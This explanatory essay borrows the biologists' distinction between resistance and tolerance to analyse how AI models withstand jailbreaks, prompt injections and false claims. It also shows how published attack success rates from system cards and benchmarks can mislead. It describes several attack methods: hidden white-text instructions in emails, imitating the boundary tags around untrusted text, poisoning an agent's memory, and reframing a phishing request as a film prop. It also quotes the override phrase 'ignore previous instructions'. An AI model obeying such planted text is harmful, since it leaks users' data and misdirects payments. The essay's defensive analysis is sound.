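# Should AI models resist manipulative inputs, or tolerate them and limit the damage?

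## Resistance and tolerance, from animal hosts to AI models

A manipulative input is text or other content meant to make an AI model do or say something its developer or user would not want. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working, to divert it from its user's task. Someone may also tell the model something false, which the model may then repeat or act on.

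Developers can make manipulative inputs fail more often by training the model to refuse them or by filtering what goes in and out. Or they can expect some attempts to succeed and limit the harm each one does, for example by letting the model draft a payment but not make it, or delete files only into a folder from which their owner can restore them. Biologists have made a similar distinction between two defences against infection since the late nineteenth century. Resistance keeps the number of parasites down, and tolerance limits the harm from the parasites that remain. Both words have stricter meanings in biology than in everyday speech, and researchers can measure each defence separately. Measuring them separately is the most useful practice for AI developers to adopt from biology.

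### Two defences against infection

Read, Graham and Råberg (2008), in *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents*, define resistance as a host's ability to limit its parasite burden, and tolerance as its ability to limit the harm a given burden does to its health. Burden is a count suited to the disease, such as parasites per microlitre of blood. Immune cells that kill bacteria provide resistance, while a gut lining thick enough to limit damage from grazing worms provides tolerance, as does quickly replacing red blood cells destroyed by malaria. In The Scientist's *Could Tolerating Disease Be Better Than Fighting It?*, the Stanford microbiologist David Schneider gave the everyday example of people who feel better after taking a painkiller for the flu, although the drug may not change the amount of virus in their bodies.

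Simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, multiplies readily in macaques, which go on to develop AIDS. The virus also reaches high levels in sooty mangabeys, monkeys that are natural hosts with a long history of infection, but they stay healthy. Råberg (2014), in *How to Live with the Enemy*, concludes that the mangabeys evolved tolerance rather than resistance. A vet who only counted sick animals would mistake this tolerance for resistance.

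The distinction between resistance and tolerance comes from research on wheat. In 1894 N. A. Cobb published a study of rust, a fungal disease, in Australian crops. Maulenbay and Rsaliyev (2024), in *Fungal Disease Tolerance with a Focus on Wheat*, trace the idea of tolerance to Cobb's work and to a 1909 paper showing that certain wheats kept high yields under heavy infection. Later plant scientists defined tolerance more precisely. Maulenbay and Rsaliyev recommend starting with the plant pathologist J. F. Schafer's definition, under which a tolerant variety loses less yield or quality than other varieties do, relative to the amount of disease.

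"Tolerance" has other meanings, which cause confusion. Many immunologists use it for a lack of immune response. Researchers who study African cattle use it for an animal's overall health under infection, whatever the number of parasites. Botanists use the word specifically to distinguish harm from burden, which neither of these other usages does.

### Telling the two apart

Suppose a researcher infects many mice of one strain, records the burden and the health of each, and plots every mouse as a dot, with burden along the bottom and health up the side. The dots drift downwards to the right. A straight line through them has the form

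health = health without infection − (harm per parasite × burden)

and each defence has its own place in the picture. The dots of a resistant strain lie further to the left, because its mice carry fewer parasites. The line of a tolerant strain is shallow, because health falls little as burden rises. Where the line meets the vertical axis, burden is zero and the height is simply the health of uninfected animals. Differences there reflect what Råberg, Sim and Read (2007), in *Disentangling genetic variation for resistance and tolerance to infectious diseases in animals*, call general vigour, and they have nothing to do with defence against the parasite. A strain of sturdy mice may look better than its neighbour at every level of infection only because it looked better beforehand.

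Two mouse strains can also have the same average health when infected because one carries few parasites but suffers badly from each, while the other carries many but suffers little from each. Someone who compared only their average health would conclude that the strains are equally well defended, and would learn nothing about how to help either.

Tolerance is harder to measure than burden because it is a slope, and a single sick mouse provides only one data point. Comparing tolerance therefore requires either many animals of each type across a range of burdens or repeated measurements of the same animal. Researchers used repeated measurements to estimate a separate slope for each sheep in a wild population. The hosts being compared must also carry the same type of parasite. Råberg points out that harm per parasite depends partly on the parasite, so a host exposed only to mild strains would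 look tolerant. Researchers can avoid this error by infecting several types of host with each of several types of parasite and comparing hosts that carry the same type.

Counting bacteria as well as deaths helps distinguish a failure to kill bacteria from a failure to tolerate them. Read and colleagues describe a study in which Janelle Ayres and David Schneider screened 1,000 lines of mutant fruit flies and found 18 that were more likely to die from infection with the bacterium *Listeria*. Twelve of these lines carried more bacteria than usual. Flies from the other six died faster without carrying more bacteria, so their mutations had most likely damaged tolerance.

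### The mouse malaria experiment

Råberg, Sim and Read knew of no earlier study that had formally separated inherited differences in resistance from those in tolerance in any animal. They used 152 laboratory mice from five inbred strains. They infected each mouse with 100,000 parasites from one of three clones of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, which causes malaria in rodents, or left it uninfected. They chose clones that grow to different densities because they needed a wide range of parasite burdens to fit a line for each mouse strain.

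The researchers weighed the mice and sampled their blood before infection and every day from day 5 to day 15. They measured burden as the peak density of parasites in the blood, which came around day 8. They measured health by each animal's lowest red-cell count and lowest weight, since anaemia and weight loss both predict death from this disease. Those low points came about two days after the peak.

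The strains differed in peak parasite density, and so in resistance. They also differed in slope, as the same rise in parasite density caused a much greater loss of red cells and weight in some strains than in others (p = 0.0002 for each measure). Both measures ranked the five strains in the same order for tolerance, which was the exact reverse of their order for resistance. For instance, DBA mice were more tolerant and less resistant than C57 mice.

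A quarter of the infected mice died or had to be killed. Including them might have distorted the slopes, because a dying animal's lowest count may just be its count on the day it died. Råberg and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis of tolerance to mice that had begun to recover. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with all 152 mice.

The reversed ranking is the most striking result, and it needs the most careful interpretation. Only one of the 120 possible orders of five strains is the perfect reverse, so chance is a poor explanation. An arithmetic artifact is harder to rule out, because tolerance is in effect harm divided by burden. If two strains lose the same weight but one carries twice as many parasites, that strain will show half the harm per parasite. It will look both less resistant and more tolerant, even without a biological trade-off.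 Balard, Jarquín‐Díaz and colleagues (2020) warn of this problem in *Coupling between tolerance and resistance for two related Eimeria parasite species*, so they also compare average burden directly with average weight loss.

In their own experiment, on 143 mice from four inbred strains and four crosses between them, resistance and tolerance were negatively related for one gut parasite, *Eimeria falciformis*, and showed no relation for its close relative *Eimeria ferrisi*. Howick and Lazzaro (2014), in *Genotype and diet shape resistance and tolerance across distinct phases*, studied ten genotypes of fruit fly with a bacterial infection and found that more resistant flies also tended to be more tolerant, to a degree that depended on their diet. *Why breed disease-resilient livestock, and how?* collects results for inbred mice with malaria, a worm or a bacterium, in which the relation also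 varies with the host and the strain of pathogen. In plants, the two defences generally coexist, according to Pagán and García-Arenal (2018) in *Tolerance to Plant Pathogens*.

A trade-off between resistance and tolerance needs to be tested for in each case, because results from five strains of mice can't show that a model with strong refusals must do more harm once someone gets past them. It is safer to conclude that the two defences can vary separately, so a ranking by one may not predict a ranking by the other.

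### Avoidance, and the damage that defence does

Råberg and colleagues suggest that their most resistant mice may have suffered most per parasite because a more aggressive immune attack does more damage to the animal's own tissue. *Disease Tolerance as a Defense Strategy* (Medzhitov, Schneider and Soares, 2012) describes such damage, known as immunopathology, as an unavoidable consequence of immune defence. It generally increases with the strength and duration of the immune response. For example, inflammation makes the lining of the airways more permeable, which can interfere with breathing.

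The best immune response is therefore weaker than the strongest one available. It balances clearing parasites against harming the host. Infections so often kill animals whose immunity is too weak that the best response still does considerable harm, so immunopathology, the damage caused by the immune response itself, is a common cause of the symptoms of infectious disease. Tolerance can shift the balance, because a body that protects its tissues well can survive a stronger and longer immune response than it otherwise could. In this respect, tolerance and resistance help each other.

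How much damage a body can tolerate also depends on which tissue is damaged. The lining of the gut renews itself within days. Liver cells work independently enough that the survivors can do the work of those that die. The body hardly replaces most nerve cells, and each of these works as part of a circuit that its neighbours cannot complete without it. Medzhitov and colleagues observe that the organs least able to tolerate damage tend to be the best protected, by structures such as the skull, the ribs and the barrier between the blood and the brain.

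Insulation of that kind resembles a third defence, avoidance, which lowers the risk of encountering the parasite. Animals avoid infection mainly through smell and taste. For example, rotting flesh gives off chemicals such as putrescine, which signal a high density of bacteria, and many animals keep away from the smell. Avoidance can also do harm, as when an extreme aversion to germs seriously handicaps a person.

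### One formula for models

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, credit the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues with pioneering the comparison between immunity and computer security through methods for detecting intruders in networks. They extend the comparison to AI agents. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, pair resistance with "resilience", by which they mean recovering from unforeseen threats and adapting to them. Resilience differs from tolerance, which means only that each successful manipulation does less harm.

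For a model that faces manipulative inputs, all three defences fit into one product:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts that reach the model, resistance lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and tolerance lowers the damage per success. The number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success gives the number of successful manipulations, which is the model's burden. Damage per success corresponds to the steepness of the biologists' line, and general vigour corresponds to how useful the system is when nobody attacks it.

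An email assistant that works in the mailbox of a bookkeeper at a small firm is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools. It reads the incoming mail, answers questions about it, drafts and sends replies, and keeps notes for later. In an invented example, the assistant receives 20 emails with hidden instructions a month and obeys one in ten, and the firm loses $500 on average each time it obeys. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. If the bookkeeper lets the assistant read mail only from known senders, and this halves the attempts, the expected loss falls to $500. Training the assistant so that it obeys only one in twenty has the same effect, as does a damage limit that halves the average loss, such as a cap on how many messages the assistant may forward in an hour. All three together reduce the expected loss to $125 a month.

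Because the factors multiply, improving one defence makes the others worth less. The forwarding cap saves $500 a month while the assistant obeys one instruction in ten, but $5 if it obeys one in a thousand. Similarly, Råberg points out that an animal with complete resistance gains nothing from more tolerance, and vice versa. The figures don't account for what each improvement costs or how attackers might change their attempts in response.

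Whether a safeguard counts as resistance or tolerance depends on how we define a successful manipulation. Suppose the hidden text leads the assistant to prepare a message with all the firm's invoices attached, but the bookkeeper sees a confirmation box before it is sent and clicks no. The box provided resistance if success means that the invoices left the firm, but tolerance if success means that the assistant did what the attacker wanted. The second definition is more useful because it reveals weaknesses in the model even when something outside the model catches the result. So a manipulation succeeds when the model, together with any filters on what it reads and writes, takes the step or makes the statement the attacker wanted, and whatever happens afterwards counts as damage.

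Under the same convention, a filter that inspects each email for suspicious wording counts as resistance, because the manipulation attempt has already reached the system and the filter will miss some of them. A rule that keeps the assistant away from unknown senders, whatever they write, counts as avoidance.

Damage per success is an average, so it can hide large differences between successful attacks. In the mouse experiment, weight did not fall linearly as parasite density rose, and losses from manipulation may not rise linearly with the number of successes either. If an assistant's first mistake gives away the mailbox password, the next nine add little to the firm's losses. Attempts also have different aims, so a careful estimate calculates the product for each kind of attempt and then adds the results. Otherwise, one instruction to empty a bank account could be averaged with a hundred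 to forward a newsletter. As with parasites, part of the harm depends on the attacker, who chooses what to ask for, so two assistants must face the same attacks before anyone can say which is more tolerant.

Average losses are not a useful guide when a single loss could be catastrophic. Sun and colleagues argue that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while advanced AI systems cannot tolerate catastrophic errors that nobody can reverse. They have a point, but it applies to some uses of a model far more than to others. When nothing can limit the damage, the only options are to avoid manipulative inputs or resist them. When a model handles a bookkeeper's email, the stakes are mostly lower and errors are easier to repair.

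The product also leaves out the harm that defences do. A false positive is a legitimate request or action that a defence blocks or interrupts, such as a real customer's order held back by a filter, and it does harm even when there are no attacks. In the biologists' picture, this harm lowers the starting point of the line, whereas immunopathology makes the line steeper because it comes with infection. A false positive is therefore closer to autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself. Shen and colleagues propose the name "autoimmunity rate" for the rate of false-positive interventions in agents. Damage limits also produce false positives, for example when the cap on forwarding stops the bookkeeper from sending 300 year-end statements.

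A test of resistance usually yields an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which means little unless the tester states how many attempts each attacker had. This rate doesn't measure the slope. To find the slope for the email assistant, a tester would have to vary the burden, as Råberg and colleagues did with their three clones. In a copy of the mailbox with invented data, the tester could let one planted instruction succeed, then five, then twenty, and record the loss each time under different permissions. A trial with a burden of zero would also show how much ordinary work each set of permissions prevents.

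### Three kinds of manipulative input

The formula treats every manipulation attempt alike, but who is harmed depends on who is trying to manipulate whom. All three kinds of attempt can reach the same email assistant.

In a jailbreak, the manipulator is a customer. For example, a customer asks the assistant to write an email that imitates a bank and asks the reader for a password. The assistant refuses, so the customer asks again, explaining that the text is a prop for a film, and the assistant writes it.

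In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into material that an AI model will read. For example, a stranger might send a bookkeeper an invoice with an instruction below it, in white text on a white background, to forward all of last year's invoices to another address. The bookkeeper's AI assistant reads the instruction even though the bookkeeper can't see it.

A manipulative input can be a false claim with no instruction in it. For example, a firm's AI assistant receives an email that says a supplier has changed banks and gives a fraudster's account number. The assistant saves the number in its notes. Three weeks later, the bookkeeper asks where to send the supplier's payment, and the assistant gives that number.

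| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Mostly people outside the conversation | The user, and people whose data the user holds | Whoever relies on the model's answer |
| Burden | Harmful requests that the model fulfils | Planted instructions that the agent follows | False statements that the model repeats or acts on |
| Damage | What the user does with the help | What the agent sends, deletes or spends | Bad decisions that follow from the statement |
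| Can anyone cap or undo it? | Seldom, once the user has the text | Often, if the agent's powers are narrow and its actions reversible | Often, if a correction comes before the decision |
| Who pays for a false alarm | Honest users with similar requests | The user whose task stops, and honest senders | The user who misses true news, and honest sources |

A mouse's defences both harm and benefit the mouse itself. Prompt injection is the closest parallel, since the bookkeeper's firm suffers both the thefts and the interruptions and can weigh one against the other. With jailbreaks, a refusal protects strangers who would have received the fake bank email but hinders someone else, such as a security trainer who wanted a mock fraud email to teach staff what to look for. The developer decides how readily the assistant refuses, and it hears from the trainer far more often than from strangers who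 never learn that a refusal spared them. Customers would probably push for protection against prompt injection and for fewer refusals, whatever the true balance of harm.

As with gut lining and nerve cells, some damage to the mailbox is easier to repair than other damage. A misfiled message is easy to put back, and so is a deleted one if the assistant can only move mail to a bin. A sent message is hard to take back, but a delay of some minutes before sending leaves time to catch it. The firm can change a leaked password but not a client's medical history, which is a reason to keep such records where the assistant cannot read them.

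A provider has fewer ways to limit the damage from a jailbreak. It can limit how many messages an account sends, or close the account, but this caps the number of people who receive the fake bank email only if the customer sends it through the assistant. The customer can avoid the cap by copying the text into another mail program. If the assistant has given the customer knowledge, such as how to make a poison, the provider can't take it back.

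The false account number does its harm more slowly. It stays in the assistant's notes and can distort every later answer that draws on them, so it resembles a parasite more closely than a single hidden instruction does. Shen and colleagues warn that one poisoned entry in an agent's memory can bias its decisions indefinitely, and they cite an attack in which three crafted records were enough to take over an agent's choice of tools more than 70% of the time. Persistence also gives the defender time. If the notes record which email each fact came from, the bookkeeper can find the entry and delete it, along with anything else from that sender. Recovering money the firm has already paid depends on the banks.

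Because of these differences, no measure limits the damage from every kind of manipulative input. Read and colleagues describe a fruit-fly gene whose effect similarly depends on the infection. Flies with a defective copy were less resistant than normal flies to some bacteria and more resistant to others. Against one species, they carried more bacteria yet lived just as long, so they had lost resistance and gained tolerance. The confirmation box shown before a message goes out limits the damage from prompt injection well, provided that the bookkeeper reads it. It does nothing against a jailbreak, because the person who clicks yes is the manipulator. And when the assistant has taken in a false account number, the bookkeeper will probably approve the payment, since the number in the box matches the one the assistant has just given her.

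## Building resistance and testing it

Where a confirmation box can't help, the model or the filters around it have to stop the manipulation earlier. Developers train models to rank instructions by source and to refuse harmful requests. They also mark untrusted text as material to read rather than obey, and run classifiers on inputs and outputs. Each method misses some manipulative inputs, and the published figures on how many get through are easy to misread.

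### How developers build resistance

An email assistant receives the developer's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the emails it opens as one long text, with markers showing where each part begins. A developer can train the model to rank these parts when they conflict, with the developer's instructions first, the bookkeeper's request second and the emails last. Some of the training documents are clean, and others contain planted instructions. The model attempts the user's task on each document, and the developer adjusts it to favour answers that complete the task over answers that obey the planted text.

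Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes training Claude models on simulated web pages that contain injections. The model earns a reward when it identifies the injections and refuses to follow them, even if the text sounds urgent or official. A model trained like this can respond to meaning as well as wording, so it can learn that an invoice shouldn't contain a request for last year's mail.

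But the model learns from examples, and it may not resist injections in documents unlike them. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a small model trained to ignore injections. On earlier benchmarks, with documents of at most a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), attacks on it almost never succeeded. When the model reviewed synthetic research papers thousands of tokens long, a planted instruction built from well-known tricks succeeded on every paper.

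Marking requires no retraining. The developer puts each email between tags and tells the model to read the text between them without following any instructions in it. A more thorough version marks the whole text by inserting an unusual character between all the words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites a Microsoft finding that such techniques make injection harder, and adds that even simple tags can help.

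A mark shows the model where text came from, but not whether the text is malicious, and it works only if the model treats the text accordingly. Attackers can also imitate the boundary. In one of the standard attacks Liu and colleagues used, the attacker writes that the original task is complete and then sets a new one. A developer can strip copies of the tags from incoming mail, but can't strip every plain English sentence that has the same effect.

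A classifier is a separate detector that estimates whether text or an action is part of an attack. Anthropic scans untrusted content for commands in hidden text, doctored images and deceptive buttons, and changes how the model proceeds when it finds one. Some of its detectors, called probes, examine the model's internal activity as it processes the text. Some products also offer an "auto mode", in which a second classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. This second classifier also counts as resistance, because it stops the step the attacker wanted.

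The two classifiers catch different things. A check on actions can catch what a check on text misses, because forwarding a year of invoices to a stranger looks suspicious however cleverly the attacker worded the email. Neither is likely to catch a payment to a real supplier at a new account number. Classifiers also vary greatly in quality. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. David C warns against block lists, the crudest kind of filter, that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways.

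None of this stops a jailbreak by the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. To prevent those, developers train models to decline harmful requests and to answer similar but acceptable ones. A model can then recognise a dangerous request, but it can't check who is asking or why. A security trainer and a fraudster may type the same request for a fake bank email. A request can also seem harmless by itself but be part of a larger, harmful job. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, describes a request for tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people. Opus 5 declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign.

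Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 61 malicious requests for a coding agent, running each one ten times. The model refused 89% of the time, and it helped with 99.8% of a matching set of sensitive but legitimate requests. These figures don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody reworded a request after a refusal. A milder option than refusal is to have a less capable model answer, as Anthropic does when safeguards on Fable 5 flag a query on certain topics (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

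All four methods look for an instruction that shouldn't be there or an act that looks harmful, so a false claim on its own can get past all of them. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that many defences fail when the attacker's task matches the user's, because the attack then reduces to disinformation. If the bookkeeper asks for a supplier's account number and an email supplies a wrong one, the assistant can correctly treat the email as data and still give the bookkeeper the wrong number.

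### The argument that some risk will remain

David C published the NCSC's argument in December 2025 to warn security professionals who assumed they had seen this problem before. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the visitor typed, so the database cannot execute the visitor's text. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

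Language models don't separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it processes a recruiter's instruction to score a CV in the same way as a hidden line in the CV that asks for approval. In David C's view, training and marking impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its powers for them. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, that organisations should manage the remaining risk continuously, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system where that risk is unacceptable.

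The argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed. Models also translate and write code by predicting the next token, and they have become very reliable at both, so the mechanism doesn't imply a minimum error rate. Experiments have to determine how low the rate can go, and in 2026 it fell a long way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts a result of zero successful attacks in 129 test scenarios with OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that the problem may never be fully solved. Whether the two conflict depends on what such a result measures.

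### Reading an attack success rate

A fixed test uses attacks collected beforehand, often against other models. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. The automated attacker in PIArena, for example, makes its text stealthier when a defence detects it and more commanding when the model ignores it. Anthropic warns in its system cards that fixed tests can create a false sense of security. Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

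Many tests fall between the two. Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan, improves through repeated attempts. For its coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used a version that had been refined on the same scenarios against older models, but not against Opus 5 itself.

A model's resistance depends as much on the task as on the attacker, so a single success rate can mislead. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Shade never succeeded in coding environments, even with 200 attempts at each goal. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, which Anthropic calls computer use, a stronger version of Shade succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. These figures are for the model with extended thinking, meaning it reasons at length before acting, and without additional safeguards. With safeguards,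 they fell to 9.7% and 57.1%.

It also helps to know how often the attacker would get the desired result without attacking. When Liu and colleagues had a small Llama model review code changes, it approved 13% without an injection and 33% under a standard injection attack, so the attack accounts for about 20 percentage points.

The number of attempts causes the most confusion. Suppose that each attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same 17.8% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

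1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ

This calculation gives 79% after eight attempts. After 200, the chance that all had failed would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, so an attacker would almost certainly succeed in every scenario. In fact, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios.

The attempts were not equally likely to succeed, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and every attack succeeds in two of them while none succeeds in the other eight. The success rate is 20% per attempt, and after 200 attempts the attacker has still succeeded in only 20% of scenarios. If one in five attempts succeeded in each scenario instead, the rate per attempt would also be 20%, but the attacker would soon succeed in all ten.

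Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between. According to Anthropic's later cards, the computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If that count applies here, no attack succeeded in three of the scenarios in 200 attempts each, while attacks on the other eleven succeeded about 23% of the time on average. Someone who deploys the model would want to know what the three had in common, which the average doesn't show. Those three aren't necessarily safe, because a scenario in which one attack in 500 works still has about a two-in-three chance of showing no successes in 200 attempts.

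### Anthropic's results from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's system cards report both rates, with and without safeguards. The table gives those for models with extended thinking.

| Model | Task, and attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Both rates with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% and 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use, 200 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% and 57.1% |
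| Opus 5 | Computer use, 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 0.25% and 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 10 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% and 3.9% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 10 | 3.70% | 8.5% | 0% and 0% |

The computer-use rows come closest to a true series, since Anthropic announced with Opus 4.6 that it would keep using the stronger attacker. The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded dropped from eleven to seven to one. But with so few scenarios, a single lucky attack can move the rate by seven points. Opus 4.8 appears to do worse with safeguards than without because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts without them to one success with them.

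Published attack success rates can rise while models improve if developers replace each test that their models have mastered. Browser attacks succeeded on 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, but the two figures come from different tests. In the Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, Anthropic explains that the new model had brought attack success on the old browser test close to zero. The company therefore hired professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to devise new attacks in 129 more complex web environments.

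The red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on other models. Opus 4.7 fared worse than Opus 4.8, with 40.0% of attempts succeeding against it, although it had been far more resistant in computer use, where the attack success rates were 0.46% for Opus 4.7 and 7.14% for Opus 4.8. Attacks developed against one model make the others look strong, so a fair comparison would develop attacks against each model and try every set on every model, much as biologists expose several types of host to several types of parasite.

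No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser environments with auto mode on. Auto mode accounts for much of this result. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 environments against another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and in 81 against Opus 4.8. With auto mode, the counts were zero and one, respectively. A firm that builds its own assistant using Anthropic's programming interface may not get this protection. VentureBeat points out that the interface lacks the safeguards built into Anthropic's own products, so the results for the model without safeguards are the relevant ones for such a firm.

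Anthropic describes the input probes and the action classifier as layers that fail independently, so that an attack must defeat each of them. If so, the chance of getting past both is the chance of getting past one multiplied by the chance of getting past the other. Anthropic's other results suggest caution about assuming independence. Probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use, and against Mythos 5 in coding they barely changed it, from 0.45% to 0.41%. Perhaps an attack subtle enough to get past a well-trained model is also more likely to get past a probe that reads the same model's internal activity.

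The Gray Swan benchmark allows comparison between companies. It builds on a public competition organised by people from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and American government AI security institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios, with goals such as stealing private data or moving money. The benchmark keeps 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. However, the attacks are fixed, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5.

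Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards defend against jailbreaks by users who want dangerous help, and they give no reason to expect that Fable 5.2 would ignore an instruction in an invoice. Its system card has a separate section on prompt injection, which is among those reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer should use the rates in that section instead of assuming that Opus 5's rates still apply. A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 but on 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5.

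### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

A test with no successes still leaves room for a true rate above zero. If attacks would succeed in a share p of all scenarios like those tested, the chance of seeing none in 129 is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

At 95% confidence, the test rules out attack success rates above 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios quickly gives nearly the same answer. By this method, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks to show that attacks would succeed in fewer than one in a thousand.

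The bound is based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts (ten per scenario) because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.23%. A second run without extended thinking also produced no successes, but it doesn't double the sample because it used the same 129 scenarios.

If the bookkeeper's firm faced 20 such schemes a month, each with ten tries, a rate of 2.3% would mean one success about every two months, while a rate of 0.01% would mean one about every 40 years. The test can't distinguish between these two rates, or between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, which had one failure with auto mode.

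The bound also covers only scenarios and attacks like those in the test. The attacks' success rates against Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the two system cards. This suggests that Opus 5 faced the same attacks, which red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7. If so, nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had also held a week-long contest in which outsiders attacked the models directly for prizes, but it was still setting up the equivalent for Opus 5 when it published Opus 5's card.

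Anthropic argues that its tests are in some ways harsher than reality. The attackers in its tests can practise on the exact scenario and retry repeatedly, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each failure. That seems right for an attacker targeting one firm. The argument is less reassuring when an attacker plants the same text on a popular web page, where it may reach 100,000 assistants, and ten of them would obey it at a success rate of one in 10,000.

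The 2026 results are compatible with the NCSC's argument because they don't show that models have a boundary between instructions and data. But they show that a determined developer can make successful attacks rare, even when skilled attackers get several tries, so "inherently confusable" is now a poor guide to how often a well-defended model will be confused. Much of the improvement in the browser came from checks placed around the model, and David C had advised designers to rely on constraints outside the model, preferably ones that don't use a language model.

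### What OpenAI and Google publish

Other developers have published less. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared system cards and found that OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not break them down by type of task or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" for Gemini 3 relative to its earlier models, but published no absolute rate.

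By early summer the gap had hardly narrowed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score of 0.963 for resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.5's predecessor had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google still gave no figure. VentureBeat rightly objects to comparing OpenAI's 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5%, because OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic's figure comes from red-teamers' new attacks in a browser.

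In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, few attacks succeeded when they came directly through the chat, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second route is the one that matters for an assistant that reads a stranger's email.

The Gray Swan benchmark compares some of these models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and 43.9% against the Luna version. Anthropic published these figures and its own models lead the ranking, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. The conditions don't seem to have favoured Claude, though, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others as offered to the public, with any protections their makers include. Google's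 Gemini 3.1 Pro has no comparable score because it was one of the models competitors had used to develop the attacks.

Even a perfect league table would only show how assistants performed in other people's set-ups. VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own injection tests, since an assistant's instructions, permissions and data all affect the outcome. A small test is useful mainly for finding serious weaknesses. If a bookkeeping firm plants 30 different malicious emails in a copy of its mailbox and the assistant obeys none of them, the firm can rule out only attack success rates above about 10%.

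## Counting the legitimate work that filters and refusals block

An assistant that blocked every email would also pass a test made up of 30 malicious ones, but it would be useless to the bookkeeper. A test of resistance therefore needs to count the legitimate work a defence blocks as well. This count matters most when attacks are rare, because even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can then block far more legitimate requests than attacks.

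### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other requests, or about 5,000. The share of blocked requests that are attacks is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.05%, the filter wrongly blocks about 500 requests, and the share of blocked requests that are attacks rises to 16%. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would barely change that share. For attacks to make up half of what it blocks, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

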